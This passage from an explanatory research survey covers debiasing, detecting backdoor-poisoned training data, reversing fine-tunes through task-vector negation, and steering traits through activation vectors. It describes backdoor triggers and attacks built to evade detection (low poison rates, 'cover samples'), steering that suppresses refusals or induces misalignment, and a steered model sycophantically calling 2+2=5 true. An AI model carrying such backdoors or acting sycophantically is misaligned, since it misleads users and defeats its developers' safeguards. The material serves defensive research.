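Almost all the benefit came from the amplification. The ordinary classifier had partly learned to recognize digits, so it got nearly half of the pattern-breaking images right, and its mistakes were an unreliable way to find them. The amplified classifier did little better than chance on these images. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) takes the idea further by treating even the few pattern-breaking examples as noise in the biased classifier's training and discarding as many as it can find beforehand.

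### Finding poisoned examples

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner, to some training images and usually gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model behaves normally except on images that contain the trigger. In these attacks, the examples that the model learns easily are the poisoned ones.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with nine attacks. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, long before the model had learned the clean images. But discarding low-loss images doesn't work well, because some poisoned images have a high loss and many clean images eventually reach a low loss.

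Their method, ABL, widens the gap. Whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean images stays around 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it still falls below that value. After 20 passes, ABL sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it raises the loss on those images and lowers it on all the others. A small sample is enough because the poisoned images share a target label, so unlearning the link between trigger and label on some of them weakens it for all of them. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the trigger's average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

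*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) amplifies the backdoor much more strongly. Its method, HARVEY, trains a model on the half of the data with the lowest loss, makes it unlearn the rest, uses it to sort the whole dataset again, and repeats. The sorting settles after about ten rounds. In the main comparison, HARVEY found more than 98% of the poisoned images in every test, and models trained on the remaining data responded to the trigger less than 2% of the time. ABL did well in most of the same tests but failed badly in some. For example, when the trigger was a faint image blended into photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, it still worked almost 100% of the time after ABL.

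HARVEY also shows that amplification can go too far. By the last round, its model favors the attacker's chosen label so strongly that it also flags most of the clean images in that class, such as ordinary airplanes if the label is "airplane". Zhao and Wressnegger recover many of them with the model from the first round, which still recognizes some ordinary features. Even after that, about a third of the images that HARVEY flagged in CIFAR-10 with one standard network were clean.

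### When the fault is not learned first

ABL assumes that a model learns poisoned images before clean ones. Li and colleagues argued that this is almost unavoidable, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a weak attack. Guo, Pintor and colleagues found effective attacks for which this assumption fails (*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, 2025). When they poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a corner pattern, ABL found 95% of the poisoned images. When they poisoned only 0.3%, it found 2%, although the trigger still worked 99% of the time on an undefended model.

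They also tried an attack with "cover samples", images that contain the trigger but keep their correct label. These give the model conflicting evidence about the trigger, so it learns the backdoor more slowly. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 82% of the time without a defense, and ABL found none of the poisoned images. ABL set aside 5% of the data in these tests, so a random choice would have caught about 5% of the poisoned images. ABL did worse than that in both failures because the images the model learned first were mostly clean.

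Guo and colleagues respond by combining a check that works for quickly learned backdoors with another that works for slowly learned ones. The combined method found at least 85% of the poisoned images in all their main tests, but it requires about ten verified clean images per class. They didn't test HARVEY, which may work better than ABL when few images are poisoned. In one of Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, HARVEY found 99% of the poisoned images when they made up only 0.5% of the dataset.

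A similar condition applies to shortcuts, which a classifier may ignore if the intended feature is easier to learn. Nam and colleagues reversed their experiment with colored digits, so that the classifier had to name the color and the digit was the potential shortcut. Color is easier to learn than shape, so the classifier did not need the shortcut and reached 99.97% accuracy. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) argues that what matters is a feature's strength, meaning how readily the network picks it up, and questions the common assumption that the simpler feature must be the misleading one.

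*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified neural network early in training. If the shortcut agrees with the correct label in a share r of the examples, the network learns it first when

**shortcut strength × (2r − 1) > strength of the real feature**

At r = 99%, a shortcut only has to be about 2% stronger than the real feature, but at r = 75% it has to be twice as strong. It is unclear how far such results extend to realistic networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that the assumption behind Just Train Twice, a popular method related to Learning from Failure, still lacks a general theoretical justification. It analyzes one small network in which training does favor the shortcut, which eventually suppresses the real feature.

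This condition matters because researchers have mostly tested these methods on datasets that meet it easily. According to *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024), the shortcut in standard benchmarks usually agrees with the label more than 95% of the time, and biases in real datasets look quite different. Nam and colleagues did get a large improvement on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair color is correlated with gender. On photographs that broke this pattern, hair color accuracy rose from 53% to 81%, close to the 83% of a method given gender labels. In at least this dataset, the biased classifier could find a correlation that nobody had added on purpose.

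## Does reversing a fine-tune's weight changes remove what it taught?

Reversing a fine-tune usually weakens the behavior, often by a lot, but it can also damage other abilities. The limited evidence on permanence suggests that reversal suppresses the behavior rather than erasing it. The method works best when the reversed step is small and the fine-tune changed little besides the behavior.

### Task vectors

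If θ_pre stands for the base model's weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is

**τ = θ_ft − θ_pre**

It holds one number for every weight in the model. Adding τ to the base model gives the fine-tuned model. Negating it means applying the general correction formula to the weights, with the base model as both original and reference:

**θ_new = θ_pre − λτ**

If training on toxic comments moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, negation with λ = 0.5 moves it to 0.485.

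The formula subtracts τ from the base model rather than from the fine-tuned model, where the subtraction would only undo the training. The base model never had that training and learned its toxicity from ordinary web text, so the formula assumes that reversing the weight changes that make a model more toxic will make it less toxic than it was originally.

To choose λ, Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that left the model's other abilities nearly intact. Image models had to keep at least 95% of their original accuracy on a control task, and language models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles could rise by at most 0.5. Because this rule limits the measured damage, the informative result is how much the behavior decreases.

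### Results in GPT-2 and image models

In the toxicity experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments. They then generated 1,000 passages from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and counted those that an automatic classifier marked as toxic.

| | Toxic passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
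| Toxic fine-tune reversed | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random weight change of equal size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Gradient ascent, or reverse training, stopped the toxic output only by destroying the model. The random change didn't reduce toxicity, so the size of the edit can't explain the drop. But the random change is a weak control because it barely affected the model. Reversing a fine-tune on harmless comments would have been a better test of whether the toxic content of the training data mattered.

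The effect was smaller in smaller models. Negation lowered toxic output from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. A random weight change in GPT-2 Small gave 3.2%. With 1,000 passages, the gap between 3.2% and 2.5% could easily be due to chance.

The image experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to written labels. Ilharco and colleagues made it forget eight tasks, one at a time, such as reading handwritten digits or recognizing traffic signs. The control task was ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In ViT-L/14, the largest version, negation lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and control accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change to the weights also lowered control accuracy to 72.9%, but left target accuracy at 60.9%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the GPT-2 control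 because both edits lowered control accuracy by the same amount.

Some tasks were much harder to remove than others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on recognizing scenes such as churches and towers fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Negation tended to work better on tasks where fine-tuning had improved accuracy more. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning adds little, its task vector gives a less clear direction to reverse.

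If so, the method is weakest when a model already shows the unwanted behavior strongly, which is when removing it matters most. For these cases, they recommend gradient ascent, followed by moving only part of the way from the original weights to the damaged weights it produces. On the image tasks, this gave a better tradeoff between forgetting and control accuracy than negation did.

### Removing what other fine-tunes share

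Plain negation did worse on a larger language model, LLaMA-2-7B. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on two collections of toxic text, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Reversing the fine-tune barely reduced toxicity on ToxiGen and harmed the model's general ability. They argue that a toxic task vector includes changes that fine-tuning on unrelated subjects also makes, and that reversing these shared changes causes the harm. In the notation b + c, the shared changes are part of c.

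In an imaginary model with only two weights, training on toxic text changes the weights by (2, 3), and training on physics problems changes them by (0, 3). The physics training moved only the second weight, so the shared direction is (0, 1). The part of the toxic-text change along this direction is (0, 3), and removing it leaves (2, 0). Reversing the whole toxic-text change would lower the second weight by 3 and probably hurt the model's physics, while reversing only (2, 0) would leave that weight unchanged.

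In this example, if the second weight contributes to toxicity as well as physics, the method leaves its contribution to toxicity in place. The size of the physics change doesn't matter, so the method would still have removed all of (0, 3) if that change had been (0, 0.1).

In a real model, the change to each layer is a matrix W rather than a pair of numbers. Damirchi and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the directions in which W can change the layer's output. These directions form the columns of a matrix U, and multiplying any vector by P = UUᵀ keeps only the part that lies along them. They calculate P₁ for the toxic fine-tune and P₂ for an unrelated one, then multiply the two. Each eigenvalue of P₁P₂ is the squared cosine of an angle between the two sets of directions. A value of 1 means a direction is fully shared, and 0 means it is at a right angle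 to everything in the other set.

They treat directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared, which corresponds to angles of less than about 23 degrees. If P_shared projects onto these directions, the part to reverse is

**W_unique = W − P_shared W**

They repeat this with other public fine-tunes of LLaMA-2-7B, including ones trained on clinical notes and on questions about the Roman Empire. The method works only if the fine-tunes change each matrix in a limited number of directions, because a change that used every direction would share all of them with any other fine-tune, leaving nothing to reverse.

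The table gives toxicity scores, where lower is better, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability. The last row has two accuracies because each toxic dataset produced its own vector.

| | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector reversed | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unique part reversed | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

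Reversing the toxic vector harmed general ability most when Damirchi and colleagues used only two chat models to find the shared part, and least when they used the whole collection. A higher threshold for counting a direction as shared left shared directions in the toxic vector, so reversing the vector did more damage. A lower threshold removed some of the toxicity from the vector along with the shared directions.

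A method called Model Surgery finds weights that matter for toxicity without amplification. It trains a simple classifier to recognize toxicity in the model's activations, then uses the classifier to choose which weights to edit. In the same comparison, it reached toxicity scores of 39.9 and 5.2 with a general ability score of 34.9.

Plain negation has also worked better on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested it in conditions where the unedited model strongly showed three bad traits. On a 100-point scale, negation lowered the score for evil from 95 to 9, for hallucination from 98 to 26, and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 92 to 32. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most about 1.5 points. The LLaMA-2 experiment used a different model, behavior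 and training set, so it is hard to know why negation did so much more damage there.

A variant called contrastive weight steering subtracts the difference in weights between a model fine-tuned to show a trait and one fine-tuned to show its opposite. This should cancel more of what the two fine-tunes share, and it did suppress the traits more strongly. But when Perin and colleagues used it against hallucination, accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. General knowledge accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%, so most of the damage would have gone unnoticed if they had tested only general knowledge.

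### Why small steps reverse best

When the weights change only slightly, the model's output changes almost in proportion. Half the change has half the effect, and the opposite change has the opposite effect. With larger changes, a squared term starts to matter. If s is the multiple of the task vector that a researcher adds, the change in some score is roughly

**as + bs²**

Fine-tuning corresponds to s = 1 and negation to s = −λ. Negation can't reverse the second term, because only the first changes sign when s does.

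Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.5 for a model's toxicity. Fine-tuning then raises toxicity by 2.5. Negation with λ = 0.25 lowers it by 0.47, close to the 0.5 that the first term alone would give. With λ = 1, negation lowers it by only 1.5. With λ = 4, the two terms cancel and toxicity doesn't change.

Small steps do little harm because training has already brought the base model's general error close to a minimum, where a small step in any direction has almost no first-order effect. Most of the damage therefore comes from the squared term, so halving λ roughly halves the reduction in toxicity but cuts the damage to about a quarter. Song and Zheng's bound for averaging two models has a similar form, in which the possible increase in error grows with the square of the distance between the models' weights.

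This reasoning applies only near the base weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may go further than that. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this on CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They replaced the model with its linear approximation at the base weights,

**f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_pre) + (θ − θ_pre)ᵀ∇f(x; θ_pre)**

where f(x; θ) is the output for input x and ∇f shows how that output responds to each weight. When they applied ordinary task vectors to this approximation, it performed the new tasks much less accurately than the real fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had therefore gone beyond the linear range, even though negation still worked.

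Their explanation is a property they call weight disentanglement, meaning that a task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. To measure it, they added the vectors for two tasks and counted how often the predictions on each task differed from those of a model with only that task's vector. Differences were rare close to the base weights but became more common as the vectors were scaled up. Networks with random weights did not have the property, so it apparently comes from pre-training.

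Reversing the weight changes nevertheless removed more of the target task from the linear approximation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the approximation itself, which kept training within the linear range. In ViT-L/14, reversing this fine-tune lowered target accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% when reversing an ordinary fine-tune. Control accuracy was 72.5% in both cases.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

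Fine-tuning a linear approximation of a model takes extra time and memory, and it doesn't guarantee that one task's vector won't affect other tasks, because a linear effect can still reach the wrong inputs. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) addresses both problems with TaLoS, a method that trains only the weights that influence the output least.

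It first estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, using the average squared gradient of the log-probabilities. It then fine-tunes only the 1% to 10% of weights that affect the predictions least and freezes the rest. Changing these weights should therefore have a nearly linear effect on the target task and little effect on other tasks.

Normally, checking for effects on other tasks would require data from all of them. Iurada and colleagues used one task to identify the 10% of weights with the least influence. When they removed those weights, accuracy on the other tasks barely changed. The same weights are apparently unimportant for many tasks, so data from one is enough to find them.

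The table shows average accuracy after negation on the tasks to be forgotten and on a control task. T5-Large is a language model.

| | ViT-L/14, target | ViT-L/14, control | T5-Large, target | T5-Large, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5% | 75.5% | 51.7% | 45.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.6% | 72.7% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 10.9% | 72.4% | 41.4% | 45.7% |
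| TaLoS | 10.7% | 73.6% | 37.2% | 45.7% |

On the image model, TaLoS did about as well as linearized fine-tuning, and each training step took a fifth of the time. On the language model, linearization made almost no difference, and even TaLoS left most of the original accuracy on the target task. Iurada and colleagues conclude that language tasks are inherently harder to negate without affecting the control task. Both this study and the one on linearized fine-tuning tested removing the ability to perform particular tasks, so it is an open question whether their methods would help as much with a trait such as toxicity.

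### Reversing an image generator's own faults

Negation can also correct a fault that nobody has labeled examples of. Image generators usually get worse when they train on their own output. One reason is that their sampling settings favor typical images over rare ones, and training on those images makes the model favor them even more. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, make a generator worse in this way on purpose and then move its weights in the opposite direction. If θ_r stands for the original weights and θ_s for the weights after a brief fine-tune on the model's own images, the corrected weights are

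**θ_Neon = θ_r − w(θ_s − θ_r)**

This is task vector negation with w in place of λ.

The researchers measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. For xAR-L, a generator trained on ImageNet, FID fell from 1.28 to 1.02. This took 750,000 generated images and added 0.36% to the computing used for the original training. With only 1,000 generated images, FID fell to 1.05.

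Alemohammad and colleagues prove that a small reversal reduces the error on real images whenever training on generated images pushes the weights against the direction that additional real data would push them. They also show that sampling settings which favor typical images tend to produce this conflict when the model is already good. As the reversal gets larger, a squared term eventually outweighs the benefit, as in the formula as + bs². In their experiments, FID improved as the reversal strength w increased, reached a best value and then got worse.

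The correction makes the generator's output more varied but individual images somewhat less realistic. Whether it helps depends on how the fine-tune damaged the model. When Alemohammad and colleagues fine-tuned on corrupted real photographs instead of generated images, reversing the fine-tune did not improve FID. Their theory also predicts that if the sampling settings favored rare images over typical ones, Neon would make a good model worse, and ordinary training on the model's own output would improve it.

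Neon's fine-tune probably changes little apart from the fault, because its training images come from the model itself and introduce no new subject or style. This is an advantage over negating a toxic fine-tune.

### Whether the skill is gone

Robot control is a harder test, because a small error early in a task can make the rest of it fail. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to perform ten skills with a simulated robot, such as opening a drawer. They subtracted the task vector for one skill at a time and then tested all ten.

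With λ = 1, five of the subtractions cut the target skill's success rate to 15% or less, while the other skills kept an average of 58% of their usual success. Three subtractions failed to remove the target skill, and the remaining two disabled every skill. At λ = 1.5, the robot failed at every skill, whichever vector the researchers subtracted.

Wang and colleagues then chose the best λ for each of the five skills they could suppress and tested the robot from new starting positions. It never succeeded at a target skill in 20 attempts. The other nine skills kept 52% of their usual success on average, but this ranged from 78% for one subtraction to 4% for another. The average similarity between task vectors did not predict which skills would survive. Subtracting two vectors at once reduced the control skills to 10% success, and subtracting three or more disabled the robot completely, even though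 the researchers had scaled the vectors down to keep the total change about the same size.

Retraining the edited model on one of the suppressed skills quickly restored that skill, which suggests that the subtraction had masked it rather than erased it.

The image experiments by Ilharco and colleagues contain a similar hint. After negation, CLIP identified handwritten digits correctly only 2.7% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. To score so far below chance, the model must still have been distinguishing the digits.

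## How is a trait found and reduced inside a model's activations?

Researchers find a trait by computing a persona vector, the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it often weakens the trait, though less consistently. Either change can also affect unrelated behavior. As with corrections to the logits, the trait returns as soon as researchers stop applying the vector.

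### Building a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, with an automated procedure that starts from a short description of a trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used this approach to find altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under ten different instructions, five that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. Models don't always follow such instructions, so GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored less.

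They then ran Qwen over the remaining answers, recorded its activations, and averaged them over all the tokens in each answer. At each layer, the persona vector is

**v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite**

Both sets of answers respond to the same dilemmas, so the subtraction cancels most of the subject matter but leaves the other effects of the instructions, such as longer or more sentimental answers.

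The procedure yields one vector per layer, and researchers have to test which one works best. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested layers from about a quarter to four-fifths of the way through each model. They discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, which helps avoid settings that work by damaging the model. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, built vectors the same way for traits as different as evil and writing in capital letters, but added them during fine-tuning rather than afterwards.

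An older method, contrastive activation addition, uses multiple-choice questions instead of written answers. It takes the activations for the answer that shows the trait and subtracts the activations for the answer that lacks it.

### Subtracting the vector or removing the component

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests subtracting persona vectors to repair unwanted changes in character after fine-tuning. If h is the current activation, the simplest edit is

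**h − αv**

where α sets the strength. Suppose that activations consist of only two numbers, and that they average (3, 1) when a model shows a trait and (1, 1) when it shows the opposite. The persona vector is then (2, 0). If the current activation is (4, 2), subtracting the vector once gives (2, 2). Subtracting it three times gives (−2, 2), far beyond the average for the opposite trait.

A researcher can instead remove only the part of the activation that lies along the vector:

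**h − ((h·v)/(v·v))v**

Here h·v is 8 and v·v is 4, so the formula subtracts the vector twice and gives (0, 2). HeadEdit uses the same operation with several directions at once. The operation can't overshoot zero, but zero is not necessarily neutral. In this example, the first number averages 1 when the model shows the opposite trait. One method that Siu and colleagues tested therefore moves the component to that average instead of zero.

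The table adds a second activation, (1, 2), which already matches the opposite trait.

| Edit | Starting from (4, 2) | Starting from (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector once | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Subtract it three times | (−2, 2) | (−5, 2) |
| Remove the component | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Move the component to the opposite average | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Subtracting a fixed amount moves the harmless activation just as far as the other one. Only the last edit leaves it alone.

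Siu and colleagues compared five methods on three small models. The two that remove or reset the trait's component of the activations worked best for suppressing refusals and for reducing bias. Results for hallucination were mixed, and two methods that add a fixed vector did well on Llama-3.1-8B. The methods also differed in which layers and tokens they changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic each one applies.

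Sun and Zhang's altruism vector worked better when added than when subtracted. In one game, Qwen received $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with three times the altruism vector added. Subtracting up to twice the vector made it slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it more generous again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. Qwen was also fairly selfish to begin with, so there was little altruism to remove.

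The judge model's ratings can also reflect what a model says rather than what it does. When Sun and Zhang added a vector for forgiveness, Qwen wrote more about rebuilding trust after a betrayal, and the judge rated it as more forgiving. But Qwen sent the other player less money, describing small sums as a cautious way to restore confidence. A judge that rates only the wording of answers could therefore select examples for a vector that changes a model's wording more than its actions.

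### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) audits two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It tests 53 traits and scores how strongly each model shows them on a 100-point scale. The paper calls a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised its score by no more than 10 points. A trait is "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. It is "intractable" if it started low and steering barely changed it, or if the procedure couldn't produce a usable vector for it.

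| | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as a clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teaching children | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Without steering, both models were resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented, and as clinicians both showed empathy and trustworthiness. Steering most strengthened traits that developers usually try to train out or limit. In Qwen3-8B, these included exaggeration, rudeness and hallucination.

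Evil was one of the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, which left nothing to average. But a vector from a less restricted fine-tune of the same model made the original express the trait, although it sometimes still refused. Failing to extract a vector from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that direction.

Zeng and colleagues also added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and in the other 40 both fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for each alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs of steerable traits, rather than the 51 pairs that included a natural trait.

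Some of these failures may be due to the size of the combined change to the activations rather than a conflict between the traits, because the researchers added both vectors at the highest strength they used and did not test random vectors of the same size. They also did not systematically test subtraction, so a trait they call "steerable" can be strengthened but may not be reducible. gpt-oss-20b judged both models, including itself, though its scores followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on three traits.

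### Reducing sycophancy with a borrowed vector

A vector can reduce a trait without being built from examples of that trait. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 multiple-choice examples and compared it with vectors for playing a skeptic, a devil's advocate or a judge. Other researchers had made these role vectors without any sycophancy data, though Kelkar and colleagues used sycophancy data to choose how strongly to steer.

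In the main test, a user stated an opinion on one of 300 philosophical questions, and the model chose between two answers. The table shows how much each vector changed the log-odds of agreeing with the user and the share of answers that agreed. The random vectors had the same size as the role vectors.

| | Gemma 2 27B, log-odds | Gemma 2 27B, share | Qwen 3 32B, log-odds | Qwen 3 32B, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
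| Without steering | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
| Sycophancy vector subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic added | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's advocate added | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge added | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

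In log-odds, the role vectors had on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. However, they changed slightly more answers than the purpose-built vector did on Gemma, and only about 62% as many on Qwen. The judge vector, for example, made Qwen much less confident in agreeing but rarely changed its answer.

The random vectors also lowered Qwen's log-odds, by about 40% as much as the role vectors did, although their effects varied widely. Part of the effect of both the role vectors and the purpose-built vector on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

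A model could also become less sycophantic by contradicting everything. To check for this, the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims from a user. Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases without steering, and also when steered with the skeptic, the judge or the purpose-built vector. With the devil's advocate, three of the 16 answers were unclear.

An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* stated that the role vectors, unlike the purpose-built one, kept the model accurate when the user was right. The revised version withdraws that claim. The original keyword-based scoring had missed correct answers, including one where the model agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. The new result is based on only 16 claims and one AI grader, which was not blinded to which vector had produced each answer.

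The role vectors were all within about 10 degrees of a right angle to the sycophancy vector. Very different directions can reduce the same behavior, so a direction that reduces it isn't necessarily its usual source. Reversing the role didn't reliably reverse the effect. Steering Gemma toward a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator barely changed its sycophancy.

### Sycophancy or damage?

A 2023 experiment, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, added a sycophancy vector to the chatbot Llama-2-7b-chat. When asked whether we should agree with someone if saying that 2 + 2 = 5 makes them happy, the model called the equation "an absolute truth and a fundamental principle of arithmetic" with the vector multiplied by 50 at layer 21.

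The steered model's claim that the equation was true could reflect extreme sycophancy or damage from the steering. The answer was fluent, and similar steering at the next layer made the model praise a user's idea of eating dessert for every meal, which suggests sycophancy. But a sycophantic model could have answered "yes, we should agree with them" without declaring the equation true. Other steered answers contained garbled words, such as "well-alone" where "well-being" would make sense, and grammatical errors and repetition became more common at multipliers above 50. Scores on a test of truthfulness also fell as the multiplier rose, but both sycophancy and damage would cause that.

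Testing a range of strengths could separate the two explanations. At each strength, a researcher would ask about the same sum in three ways, with the user claiming that the answer is 5, claiming that it is 4, or giving no opinion. As the strength rises, a sycophantic model should accept 5 more often in the first case and stay correct in the other two. A damaged model should start making mistakes in all three, at about the strength where its grammar fails. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how much damage any push of that size causes. Both explanations may also hold, with sycophancy at moderate strengths and damage at high ones.

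Testing steering at a single strength can mislead, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows. The paper counts how many of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to 313 harmful requests were both harmful and coherent when the model was steered toward misalignment. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was also harmful. At strength 3, only 63 were coherent, and at strength 5, only four. The count is therefore small at low strengths because the steering is too weak, and at high strengths because the model writes nonsense.

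Damage to the model can also look like a successful correction. At high strength, the pacifist vector made Qwen 3 32B repeat "the truth that is the truth". Kelkar and colleagues treat a 50% rate of agreement as a warning sign because a broken model picks between two answers roughly at random. For Qwen, such damage would look like a drop in sycophancy from 84% to 50%, much larger than any real improvement they measured.

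According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), the breakdown happens because a strong push moves a model's activations outside the small region where they usually stay. The model's later layers learned to process activations from that region and become unreliable outside it. The paper assumes this explanation rather than proving it, but it fits the pattern of mild effects followed by collapse.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, avoid the problem by finding the widest range of steering strengths at which a model's text doesn't break down. They then test five evenly spaced strengths within that range and measure how quickly each behavior changes.

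### Prompts on which steering backfires

Even at a safe strength, a vector that works on average can fail on many individual prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used contrastive activation addition to steer Llama-2-7B-chat toward 36 behaviors. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

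Averaging hides this variation. If two training examples both give an activation difference of (2, 0), their average is also (2, 0). Differences of (5, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same average, but the resulting vector points the wrong way for the second example. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check how similar the directions are before steering, using the data they built the vector from.

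Rewording the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven types of prompt produced vectors that sometimes pointed in very different directions but performed about equally well. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behavior well. Both studies used one older model and multiple-choice questions, so the proportions may differ for newer models and written answers.

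Steering can have worse side effects on unfamiliar prompts even when the intended effect survives. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built steering vectors from English data and tested them in four other languages. When the vectors were computed as a simple difference of averages, the target concept appeared about as strongly as in English, but the drop in how well answers addressed the question grew from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale.

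Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompting. No activation steering method produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. They tested adding concepts, so the results might differ for removing faults.

### Effects on other safety behavior

Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behavior affected 66 others in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the behavior pairs they tested showed a significant effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depended on the direction of steering. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering made the model either more elaborate or more terse.

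The angle between two traits' vectors is a poor predictor of whether steering one trait will change the other. These side effects often depend on which trait is steered, which a single angle can't capture. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best measure of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector at a right angle to the refusal vector can still weaken refusals.

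Siu and colleagues found similar links between safety behaviors. Steering against hallucination made some models' answers more politically left-leaning and others' more right-leaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against one kind of hallucination could make the model more likely to answer harmful requests and more openly biased. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a test of general ability would have missed most of these effects.

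Siu and colleagues reduced the side effects by steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of prompts that needed it. For refusals and hallucination, this usually worked as well as steering on every prompt and changed other behavior less. It worked poorly for bias because the test prompts looked too much like ordinary instructions, so the steering often switched on when it shouldn't have.

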